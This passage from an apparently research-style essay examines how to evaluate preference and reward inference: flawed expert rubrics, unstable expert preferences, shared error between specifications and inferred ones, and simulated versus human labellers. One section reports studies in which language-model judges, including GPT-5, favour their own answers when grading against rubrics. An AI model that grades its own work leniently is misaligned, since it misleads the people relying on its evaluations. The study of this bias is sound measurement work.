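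The weights in an expert's rubric can also be a problem. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks. In 10 of them, requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential made up more of the score. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a human-written rubric whose verdict depended on whether a reply named a particular breakfast item, while the reply that people preferred stood out for its coherent story.

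Rubrics can still be useful despite these faults. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people used human-written rubrics to choose between replies, and their choices matched the recorded preferences 92 percent of the time. A rubric can evidently settle most choices of that kind and still be a poor ground truth for a method that finds something its writer forgot.

### Experts' rules and their own judgments

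If a written rule captures an expert's preference, it should help predict that expert's judgments. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers edited a language model using a few of each expert's scores and a description of the expert's background, then measured how often it predicted the expert's other scores exactly. Adding each expert's own account of how they assign scores lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Average accuracy fell from 29.4 to 26.3 percent.

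It would be easy to conclude that experts don't know their own rules, but the evidence for that is weak:

- The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers tried only one editing method. Most work on such methods concerns factual knowledge, not styles of judgment.
- The experts described their criteria after they had scored the proposals, so some descriptions may be rationalizations or reflect a change of mind.
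- The percentages suggest that six of the seven losses amount to only one to three predictions each. One expert accounts for nearly half of the total decline.
- Adding the experts' reasoning about example proposals also lowered accuracy for seven of them. This would happen if the editing method simply handled longer descriptions badly.

A useful control would be to give the model a different expert's criteria. If those did just as much damage, the problem would be the method, not what the experts had written. Lin and colleagues may still be right that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

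The conflict is sharper in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional grades answers to clinical tasks with rubrics that three or more physicians wrote and revised, according to the abstract reproduced on Wizwand. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians' own answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access, while OpenAI's system for clinicians scored 59.0. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. The benchmark also contains about 3.5 times the usual share of cases that OpenAI's models found difficult, which should, if anything, have lowered the models' scores more than the physicians'.

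Skalnes and colleagues found something similar on the original HealthBench. Physicians' rubrics gave a physician's answer a higher score than a deliberately bad one only about 60 percent of the time. The bad answers came from a model instructed to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. Skalnes and colleagues note that this method does not reliably produce bad answers, so some may have been decent.

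The answers and rubrics that physicians write are both evidence of what they think a good answer is, but here the two conflict. A method that learned the physicians' habits perfectly from their answers would get a mediocre score against the rubrics.

The rubrics may accurately describe what physicians want. Listing what a good answer needs is easier than writing one, especially when several physicians pool their ideas, so the answers physicians write may fall short of what they want.

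But the rubrics may also omit brevity, as in the worked example. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while model answers typically run from 200 to 500. If each rubric item takes about 20 words to satisfy, a 94-word answer can satisfy four items and a 300-word answer can satisfy 15. Unless the rubric deducts points for length, the longer answer will usually score higher, even if a reader would have preferred the shorter one.

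Neither the rubrics nor the physicians' answers are ground truth by default. Researchers could test them by showing physicians and patients pairs of answers, without revealing who wrote them, and seeing whether these readers choose the answers with higher rubric scores. The rubrics are deficient if readers prefer the short answers, but if they prefer the long ones, physicians' answers are a poor guide to what physicians value.

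### Whether there was a preference to record

A rule and a judgment can also conflict because the expert had no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, had a correlation close to zero. Converse called such answers *non-attitudes*. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

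The other line of research concerns *constructed preferences*, which Paul Slovic described in a 1995 paper. People do respond to the options, but they put a preference together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one option and then rate the other higher. Their choice may also depend on whether they read about a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent mortality rate.

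An expert filling in a form could easily do the same. Suppose the physician has 100 points to divide and gives 50 to accuracy, 30 to safety and 20 to brevity, which makes a point of accuracy worth two and a half points of brevity. If someone asked her how much brevity she would give up for a point of accuracy, she might say one point. Both answers could be sincere, but a method that infers her preferences can't match both.

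Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in two sets of ratings that people gave to chatbot prompts and replies. In one set, PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35 points. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

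In the other set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Among ratings of requests that the researchers considered to mean the same thing, 16.7 percent differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are. The 25 cases come only from ratings already known to be inconsistent, and the researchers had to judge why each inconsistency arose. The equivalent requests came from only three pairs. The raters were also ordinary annotators, whereas a physician has presumably thought about medical advice before. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that even sophisticated people lack stable opinions on questions they have never considered, and few physicians have had to choose a numerical weight for brevity.

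When Lin and colleagues' experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were the same, although all the others had moved by just one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so there may have been very few proposals.

The same data also support the view that some preferences are stable. In PluriHarms, about 71 percent of the ratings of equivalent requests were consistent by the researchers' standard. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that real preferences exist and list four signs of them. A real preference stays the same over time and when the wording changes, predicts what the person chooses, and fits with the person's related attitudes.

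All four are practical to check with an expert. The physician could fill in the form again a few weeks later, and answer once by dividing points and once by making trade-offs. Researchers could then see whether her weights predict which replies she sends to patients, and whether her weight for safety fits with how strongly she objects to a missing warning. Repeating even 5 percent of the questions would give partial information for a modest amount of extra work.

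The checks have limits, because an expert whose answers change may have learned something in the meantime. An expert can also be consistent while understanding a question differently from the person who asked it. One physician might take "brevity" to mean few words and another to mean quick to understand. Repeating the question won't reveal this, so researchers also have to ask what each physician means.

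An expert may be surer of some parts of a specification than others. The physician may be certain that a reply must warn about overdoses but have no firm view on whether brevity should have a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. If she keeps accuracy at 0.5 and safety at 0.3 but gives brevity 0.1 one week and 0.3 the next, her two specifications have a cosine of 0.95. There would then be little reason to prefer a method that scores 0.99 against one of them over a method that scores 0.96.

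### Treating the specification as evidence

If experts' specifications are informative but often wrong, a method can use them without taking them literally. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is based on this idea. Booth and colleagues describe it as treating a written reward as an observation about the designer's true goal and trying to infer that goal. They see their results as support for this approach, because many of their participants wrote rewards that were correct in some layouts and wrong in others.

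A simplified calculation shows the difference this can make. Suppose the physician writes 0.625, 0.375 and 0, and there are two possibilities. Either patients don't care about brevity and her weights are correct, or their true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and she forgot it. Before seeing her weights, someone considers the two equally likely. If brevity doesn't matter, she will certainly leave it out. If it does matter, there is a 50 percent chance that she will forget it. By Bayes' rule:

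P(brevity matters | she left it out) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

Reply B is better by 0.7 if brevity matters, and reply A is better by 0.125 if it doesn't. On average, B is better by 1/3 × 0.7 − 2/3 × 0.125 = 0.15. A chatbot that took the physician's weights literally would send reply A, but one that allowed for her having forgotten something would send reply B.

The answer depends on how often experts forget things. If the physician would forget brevity only 10 percent of the time, the probability that it matters falls to 0.09, and reply A comes out ahead by 0.05. Inverse reward design therefore needs a realistic account of experts' mistakes. Existing studies suggest some of what it should include, such as the tendency to judge single moments instead of totals and to leave routine requirements unstated.

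Once researchers use the physician's weights as evidence for an inference, a close match with those weights is no longer an independent check on it. Patients' later choices between replies could serve as one, as long as the method had not already used them.

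## When the specification and the inference share a source

A match score is less convincing if the specification and the inference are not independent, just as two witnesses' matching stories are less convincing if they talked to each other first. When people write the specification, errors can pass from the expert to the method, from the method to the expert, or to both from a shared source.

### Irrelevant content and shared error

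In a 1950 paper, the testing specialists Brogden and Taylor classified the ways a criterion can be biased. They defined bias as anything other than measurement and sampling error that makes scores on the criterion deviate from the true scores. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, lists four biases adapted from theirs: criterion deficiency, criterion contamination (extraneous content), unequal units of measurement and wrong weights for the parts.

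The classic example of contamination is a supervisor who knows an employee's test score. Suppose a company gives all new employees an aptitude test and a year later checks the scores against supervisors' ratings. A supervisor who has seen a high score may expect good work and rate ordinary work generously. The scores and ratings will then agree even if the test doesn't predict how well employees work. The remedy is to hide the scores from supervisors until they have submitted their ratings.

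Supervisors' ratings also depend on whom they like. *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation* (Lefkowitz and Battista, 1995) found that liking was very strongly associated with ratings, independent of the employee's ability. This also contaminates the ratings, but it usually makes a written test look worse, because liking adds variation that the test can't predict and so lowers the correlation. The correlation would rise only if the company used a measure that charm also affects, such as an interview.

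A small model shows how much difference this makes. Let the target preference T have a variance of 1 across a set of replies. The expert specification scores each reply as S = T + e, and the inferred specification scores it as I = T + f. The errors e and f each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to T. Then:

corr(S, I) = (1 + cov(e, f)) / 2

If the errors are independent, their covariance is 0 and the two specifications correlate at 0.50. If half of each error's variance comes from a common source, the covariance is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.75. The inference is no better in the second case, because its correlation with the target preference is 1/√2, or 0.71, in both.

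| Inferred specification | Correlation with expert specification | Correlation with target preference |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance 1, none shared | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Error variance 1, half shared | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Error variance 1, all shared | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Error variance 0.25, none shared | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| No error | 0.71 | 1.00 |

An inference that shares half its error with the expert gets a higher match score than a perfect inference. Irrelevant content that affects only the expert specification lowers the score. If it adds another 1 to the variance of S, the correlation in the top row falls from 0.50 to 0.41.

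### Irrelevant items in expert rubrics

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for financial research questions. Experts write general guidance once. For each question, one model then looks up or calculates the values a correct answer should contain, and a model from another developer checks them against the sources. Ordinary code enforces rules, such as giving more than half of the points to the requested content. The models never see the expert's rubric.

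Lee and colleagues compared the results with expert rubrics from three benchmarks. For one of them, *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026), former investment analysts and bankers wrote 11,543 items for 220 questions. One question asks for Tesla's revenue breakdown for the most recent quarter, yet 7 of the 16 expert items require full-year figures. A generated rubric that keeps to the question can cover at most 9 of the 16, a recall of 0.56. Zhang and colleagues label five of the 16 items essential, and none of those concerns the full year, so comparing only the essential items would avoid the problem in this case.

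Irrelevant items in an expert's specification don't penalize all methods equally. Lee and colleagues counted how many of the experts' criteria each method addressed, ignoring whether it gave the right values. On FrontierFinance, FinAutoRubric covered 44.6 percent, while Qworld, which expands each question into many scenarios and perspectives, covered 68.1 percent. But Qworld's rubrics agreed least with the experts' rubrics about which answers were better. A method that lists everything will include some of the expert's irrelevant items along with the relevant ones, so it will share those errors with the expert.

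Lee and colleagues also had three in-house analysts compare the generated and expert rubrics for 45 questions, without telling them which was which. The table shows their choices alongside Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rubrics rank the same answers identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Kendall's tau | Chose generated rubric | Tie | Chose expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
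| BigFinanceBench | 0.62 | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 0.51 | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.68 | 33 | 2 | 10 |

The analysts preferred the generated rubrics most often on the benchmark where those rubrics agreed least with the experts' rubrics. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with irrelevant items lowering the match score.

Lee and colleagues also report errors in three of the 45 expert rubrics, including a Tesla sales figure that one analyst traced to the wrong quarter. A fourth rubric, about the debt of the shopping company QVC, calculates annual earnings of $888 million but then divides by $880 million, so no answer can satisfy both the item for the method and the item for the result.

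The analysts' verdict isn't fully independent either. FinAutoRubric's bank of reusable criteria is based on questions from in-house analysts, and in-house analysts also judged the rubrics, so the criteria and the judgments may both reflect the firm's view of what a good rubric looks like. Two of the three judges also used an AI assistant to check figures, and one of them had it draft the wording of explanations. The assistant can't account for the whole result, because the third judge didn't use it and still preferred the generated rubric for 34 of the 45 questions. Analysts from another firm would provide a better test.

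### One person supplies the data and the target

Suppose the physician has just treated a patient for liver damage. That afternoon she chooses between pairs of chatbot replies and favors the ones that warn about alcohol. She then writes a rubric with three items about alcohol. The preferences inferred from her choices will closely match her rubric, although both exaggerate how much she normally cares about alcohol.

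If she writes the rubric several weeks before or after making the choices, a passing influence of this kind will probably affect only one of them. A lasting quirk would still affect both, so researchers need a rubric from someone else to detect it.

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, come close to using one source for both the specification and the inference. Their method infers a rubric from reviewers' comments on passages of text, uses it to predict further comments and revises it where the predictions fail. To score the inferred rubrics, they needed expert rubrics for comparison, but public collections of real comments rarely include any. They therefore took expert rubrics in six fields, had a language model write comments based on each one, inferred a rubric from those comments and compared it with the original. On a scale of 0 to 10, the inferred rubrics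 averaged 9.2 for covering the original's criteria and 7.8 for avoiding inappropriate ones.

This is good evidence that the method can recover a rubric from comments that follow it. But real reviewers may object to things no rubric mentions and ignore items their rubric contains. The same paper has some evidence that this matters. The learned rubric improved predictions of new comments by an average of 2.7 points out of 10 across the six fields with synthetic comments, but by only 0.4 and 0.7 points on two sets of real comments. The comparison is rough, because one real set had only seven documents to learn from and predictions for the other were already good without a rubric. Yoshida and colleagues describe the synthetic comments as a proof of concept. A stronger test would use experts who commented on documents in the course of their work and wrote down their criteria separately.

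### The expert sees a model's work

Errors can also pass from the model to the expert. A physician who has just read a chatbot's reply that lists doses for every body weight may decide that a good reply must include them. *RubricBench* guards against this by having people write rubrics without seeing the answers.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly people follow a model's suggestions. They hired 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations, including some about Covid vaccination in New York. Some participants saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's suggested labels next to the text, and some saw those labels already highlighted on the form. A label counted if at least three of five people chose it.

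GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the difference came from the people's labels. People working alone gave the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people with suggestions gave it to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect.

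The suggestions may have improved some labels. Schroeder and colleagues raise the possibility that suggestions teach newcomers how to do a complex task, but the experiment has no outside standard that could show whether this happened. Even if every change improved a label, 0.79 doesn't measure how well GPT-4 agrees with people's own judgment.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) gives little support for the idea that experts would be more confident than these online workers in rejecting bad suggestions. Its expert annotators' agreement with a model averaged 43.9 percent when they worked alone and 71.5 percent when they saw the model's suggestions.

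A language model that drafts the rubric for an expert to edit is likely to have at least as much influence. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, all five people accepted 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted on the form, the highest figure for any way of presenting them. The risk presumably depends on what the model contributes. AI agents helped the experts who reviewed FrontierFinance's rubrics remove subjective phrasing and repetition, which seems safer than having a model propose the items. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the experts would have done without the agents.

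In all these cases, researchers could expose the influence with a control group of experts who write their specifications unaided. They would then score the method against both the assisted and the unaided specifications. If it matches the assisted ones much better, the higher score is not evidence that the method has inferred what unaided experts want.

### The method receives the expert's feature list

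Many studies of reward learning fix the features in advance and infer only their weights, which settles much of the comparison before any inference takes place. In the medical example, a program given only the names accuracy, safety and brevity could weight each at 1/3. The cosine similarity between those weights and the expert's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be 0.94, almost the same as the 0.95 for the inferred weights that led to the patient getting the wrong reply.

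Comparing the inferred weights with the expert's also can't detect features missing from the list they share. Suppose patients also care about plain language, with a weight of 0.4 on the same scale, but the expert didn't list it. The method might recover the expert's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 exactly and have a cosine similarity of 1 with them, but its cosine similarity with the patients' weights would be only 0.84.

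Rubric generators can receive such a list less directly. *RubricRAG* finds 20 medical questions similar to the one at hand and gives the model the rubrics physicians wrote for them. The model doesn't receive the rubric it is trying to match, but it does receive examples of how physicians on the same project write rubrics. If they habitually include an item about when to seek emergency care, the model can add one too without inferring anything about the question at hand.

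For reward functions, equal weights are a baseline that shows how much of the score comes from the feature list alone. The equivalent for rubrics is to prompt the model with rubrics for unrelated questions from the same project. *RubricRAG* includes a version with randomly chosen examples. If that version matches the physicians better than a model with no examples does, much of the gain probably comes from house style. Neither baseline detects something that both the specification and the inference leave out. To find such omissions, researchers have to give the method more features than the expert named, or let it propose its own, and then ask patients about any it adds.

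### The model has already read the target

A model that read a benchmark's rubrics during training could reproduce them from memory. This is hard to prove for any particular rubric, because developers rarely publish their training data. Something similar may have happened in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Some of the models' errors clustered at the extremes, as one would expect if the models had seen some of the answers.

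Lee and colleagues ran each model in an isolated environment, blocked two websites that host benchmark data and searched the logs for attempts to open a benchmark. These measures can stop a model from looking up a rubric but not from remembering one from training. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used only coding problems dated after January 4, 2025, which limits memorization as long as the models finished training before then.

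Unpublished rubrics allow a more direct check. Zhang and colleagues have more than 4,500 annotated questions but have released only 220. If a method matched the released rubrics much better than unreleased ones of similar difficulty, memorization would be the likely reason.

### One model family does everything

*RubricRAG* uses models from Alibaba's Qwen family to find similar questions, write rubrics, judge whether items match and write the bad answers that test the rubrics. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* uses Google's Gemini models to write the synthetic comments, infer the rubrics and score the match. If models in the same family make the same mistake about what matters, the judge may accept that mistake as correct.

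Pombal and colleagues tested whether models favor their own work when they check answers against a rubric. They used items that a program can verify, so they knew which answers had failed. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failed item when the answer was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Such mistakes were uncommon, since 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts on these problems were right. On medical conversations, where the standard was a majority vote of five models, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100. But Llama 4 Maverick graded its own medical answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

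The bias can extend to models related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge favors models trained on its own text, on text from a model in its direct line of descent, or on text from another model in its family. These experiments tested the grading of answers. Deciding whether two rubric items mean the same thing is a narrower task, so the bias may be smaller there.

Yoshida and colleagues repeated part of their study with DeepSeek and GPT models predicting the comments. Learned rubrics still helped, so Gemini's preference for its own writing can't explain all of the benefit. But Gemini was still the judge, and they didn't repeat the comparison between inferred and original rubrics.

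Using several model families helps but doesn't guarantee independent errors. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they come from the same developer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama and GPT-4, which come from different companies, agreed with each other more than either did with people. Llama's labels had an average F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's and 0.44 against those of people working alone.

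*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an even stronger relationship, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures exaggerate the problem. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, their errors will correlate perfectly even though neither has made a mistake, because both are scored against the same tosses.

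The best check is to have people judge a random sample of the item pairs without knowing which model wrote them. If they accept far fewer matches than the model did, the match score is too high.

### Separating shared preference from shared error

The specification and the inference can legitimately share some things. If a physician's choices and her rubric both express what she wants, they ought to agree, and a researcher who removed everything they had in common would also remove the preference. In the model above, the correlation of 0.50 comes entirely from T, which S and I share. The premise requires only that the errors in S and I be independent.

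Whether the physician's taste for brevity counts as an error depends on whose preference the study is about. If the chatbot is for her own use, her taste is part of the target, and she can supply both the choices and the weights as long as she does so on different occasions. If the chatbot is for patients, her taste would introduce the same error into both, so the choices and the weights have to come from different people.

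Changing one source at a time is a good way to look for shared error, but the results can be ambiguous. If the match falls when a second physician writes the rubric, the two physicians may simply want different things. Outside measures of what patients want can help, though one is not enough. Suppose the expert and inferred specifications correlate at 0.75, and each correlates at 0.50 with how often patients choose each reply. There are two explanations:

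- The specifications share half of their error, and all three measures correlate with the target preference at 0.71.
- The specifications share no error and are both good, with a correlation of 0.87 with the target preference. The patients' choices are a poor measure, with a correlation of 0.58.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking a different group of patients to rate the same replies. Suppose these ratings also correlate at 0.50 with each specification. If the specifications share error, the correlation between the patients' choices and ratings should be 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50. If the specifications are good and the patient measures are poor, it should be 0.58 × 0.58, or 0.33.

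With 100 replies, each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.08, so reliably telling 0.33 from 0.50 would take several hundred replies. The errors in the patient measures must also be independent of each other. If the same confident tone impressed both groups of patients, their choices and ratings would correlate too strongly, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the physician and the method shared an error.

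## Simulated users and taught preferences

Researchers can avoid the errors in an expert's specification by defining the target preferences themselves. They can program a simulated user, or teach real people a rule and then try to recover it. It is still hard to know how a preference turns into choices, and a simulation has to assume an answer.

### How a simulation works

A simulation of patients who compare medical replies has four steps:

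1. The researchers draw a set of weights, such as 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for brevity.
2. The computer makes noisy choices between pairs of replies. Reply B's lead of 0.7 over reply A gives it a 67 percent chance under the Bradley-Terry model, so the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and records B if the number is below 0.67.
3. The method receives the replies and the choices, but not the weights, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them.
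4. The researchers compare the two sets of weights, then repeat the process with new simulated patients.

This can expose real faults. If A and B were the only pair, 100 choices would estimate the lead of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.21, and 10,000 choices would reduce that to 0.02. But even a million choices wouldn't reveal the three weights, because many combinations of weights produce the same lead. A simulation would show that the researchers need more varied pairs. It can also catch programming errors and show how many choices a method needs.

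It is a much weaker test of whether the method will work on people, because step 3 reverses the formula that produced the choices in step 2. For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate show mathematically that a method using either of the usual models of noisy behavior is guaranteed to learn a reward that correctly ranks all ways of behaving, if that model is exactly right. In a simulation that builds in the same model, the method must therefore succeed unless there is too little data or a mistake in the program.

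Scientists who study inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from measurements, call this an *inverse crime*. It means testing a method on artificial data generated by the same model the method uses to interpret the data. A CT scanner, for example, reconstructs the inside of a body from the X-rays that pass through it. If the reconstruction software and the simulation both leave out scattering, the picture will look better than one from a real patient. The usual remedy is to generate the data with a different or more detailed model.

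### When the choice rule is wrong

A driving example shows what can happen when the two models differ. A delivery car can take either of two one-way roads. It loses 1 point for each square it drives, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. The direct road is 5 squares long, and the other is 11 squares long and has a coin near the start. A simulated user compares two clips, each showing the first three squares of one road.

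One reasonable way to choose is to compare the total reward within each clip. Another is to compare regret, which here means how far the driving in the clip falls short of the best possible trip.

| | Coin road | Direct road |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total for the whole trip | 50 − 11 + 1 = 40 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the simulated user follows total reward. The coin road leads by 1, so the user picks it 73 percent of the time. The method knows the cost of a square and the value of the destination, and has to infer the value of the coin, c. If it wrongly assumes that the user follows regret, it compares a whole trip worth 39 + c with one worth 45:

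P(coin road chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − 6))

This equals 0.73 when c is 7. More choices would only make the method converge more closely on that wrong answer. A car that used it would take the coin road, which would appear to be worth 46, and lose 5 points under the true reward. The inferred weights would still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true ones, because the destination's 50 points dominate both sets of weights.

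| Rule the user follows | Rule the method assumes | Inferred value of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Total reward | 1 |
| Total reward | Regret | 7 |
| Regret | Total reward | −5 |
| Regret | Regret | 1 |

A researcher who used the same rule on both sides would get a perfect result with either rule and have no warning of the results in the other two rows.

The mistake in the third row is the more likely one with real people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues write in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most research assumes people follow total reward. They taught people how a similar driving game awards points and asked them which of two paths they preferred. Neither rule described people especially well, but in one control group regret, the less common assumption, predicted 68.8 percent of the choices, compared with 53.7 percent for total reward.

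Small errors in the assumed model can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate studied methods that are slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts future rewards. They measured the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1. However small the mistake about discounting, this error can be about 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of only 0.5 between the standardized rewards.

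This happens because a reward can include terms that cancel out exactly at one discount rate, such as a bonus for entering a place and a penalty for leaving it. These terms don't affect behavior at that rate, so a method can't detect them. At a slightly different rate they no longer cancel, and if they are large enough, the difference can outweigh the rest of the reward. This is a worst case, and ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid it. Some mistakes are harmless, such as being wrong about how noisy a person's actions are, which doesn't change the ranking the method learns.

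*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites more practical evidence. A 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues found detectable differences between human data and data generated by the standard models. Another study, by Chan and colleagues, found that a wrong model of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. This second finding is more encouraging than the worst case and suggests that a better choice rule is worth having even if it isn't perfect.

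People's choices also depend on what they believe. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group of 46 people a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws and another group of 46 a video of it crashing. A third group of 46 saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, either quickly or more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe drive. The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the no-video group, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

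These participants presumably had the same attitude to speed and safety, on average, before they saw the videos. A method that ignored their beliefs would infer that the people who saw the crash cared less about saving time, when they may simply have trusted the car less. Testing the method on simulated users whose choices depend only on their weights can't reveal this problem.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated users with mistaken beliefs about how often a car on a small grid would move at random. When the car never moved at random, training on choices from a user who knew this led to an average score of 7.92 points, compared with 1.71 for a user who expected random moves 30 percent of the time. Correct beliefs led to the best score at three of the four rates of random moves. The exception was the 10 percent rate, where a user who wrongly believed the car never moved at random led to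 a score of 3.11 points, compared with 1.47 for a user with correct beliefs.

### Human and synthetic labels

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to replace it with people. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated two-legged figure that learned to stand, walk and run. Their synthetic labeler always preferred the clip with the higher total under the simulator's built-in reward, an approach they describe as the most common in the field. The method that learned from the labels also assumed that people prefer the higher total, so the setup comes close to an inverse crime.

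For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair of clips, and the most common answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people took part. The first 190,000 steps of training included ten rounds of feedback, each using 100 labeled pairs. The figure then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. The table shows its performance on the built-in reward, where 1 equals the performance of a figure trained directly on that reward.

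| Task | Human labels, during feedback | Synthetic labels, during feedback | Human labels, after feedback | Synthetic labels, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and synthetic labels gave nearly the same results while feedback continued, but synthetic labels gave better results after it stopped. Someone who had tested the method only with synthetic labels would have expected almost perfect standing, but the result with human labels was 0.61.

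Metcalf and colleagues think people found it harder to guide the figure once its movements were close to the target. But the built-in reward both produced the synthetic labels and scored the results, which gives those labels an advantage. People may have had a different idea of what it means to stand well. Their agreement with one another had risen by the end from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they were not simply guessing. But they could have agreed because they all missed the same small flaws.

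Metcalf and colleagues also note that the figure that people had taught to walk was actually running, since both feet left the ground. Its score of 0.80 does not show this. New judges could compare the finished movements from both kinds of training without knowing which was which. The fault would lie in the built-in reward if they preferred the figures trained on human labels, and in the human labels if they preferred the others.

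The first round of feedback is easier to interpret, because people and the synthetic labeler judged the same clips. After a short period of training, human labels gave better results on all three tasks, even when measured by the built-in reward. For walking, the score was 0.87 with human labels and 0.69 with synthetic ones. The clips mostly showed random movements, and people often called them a tie, while the synthetic labeler always picked a winner. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties explain the advantage. When two clips show random movements, a difference of a fraction of a point in reward is probably not very informative about walking.

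Agreement between the human and synthetic labels was a poor predictor of how similar the results would be. In that first round, the labels matched on 75 percent of the pairs for walking and only 58 percent for running, but the scores were much closer for running, at 1.01 and 0.96.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are useful for developing methods and comparing versions of them. The results support this for early training, but they don't support using the final score from synthetic labels to predict what people's labels would achieve.

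### Teaching people a pricing rule

Another way to have a known target without a simulated chooser is to teach people a rule and see whether anyone can recover it from them. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, did this with imaginary diamonds. Nine undergraduates each saw 100 diamonds on a screen, with ratings from 0 to 10 for cut, color, clarity and carat, or weight. They guessed each price and then saw the correct one, which came from this rule:

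price = 200 × cut + 50 × color + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + random error

The random error had a standard deviation of 300. Nobody told the students the rule, so they had to learn it from the feedback.

John and Edwards then estimated each student's weights by running a regression on the student's guesses, by asking the student to rank the four attributes, and by asking for ratios. For the ratios, the least important attribute got 10 points and the student decided how many times more important each of the others was. To score each set of weights, they used it to price the 100 diamonds and correlated the results with prices from the true weights.

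| | Correlation with the prices shown | Correlation with prices from the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Students' guesses, last 50 diamonds | 0.76 | |
| Weights from regression on guesses | | 0.97 |
| Weights from ratios | | 0.94 |
| Weights from rankings | | 0.94 |
| Equal weights | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Carat alone | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The figures for students are medians. The correlation of 0.76 between guesses and prices is below the 0.84 that a student could have reached by considering only carat, and only slightly above the 0.73 that someone who had learned nothing would have reached by adding up the four ratings. These baselines also make the 0.94 for stated weights less impressive, though it is still clearly better than 0.86.

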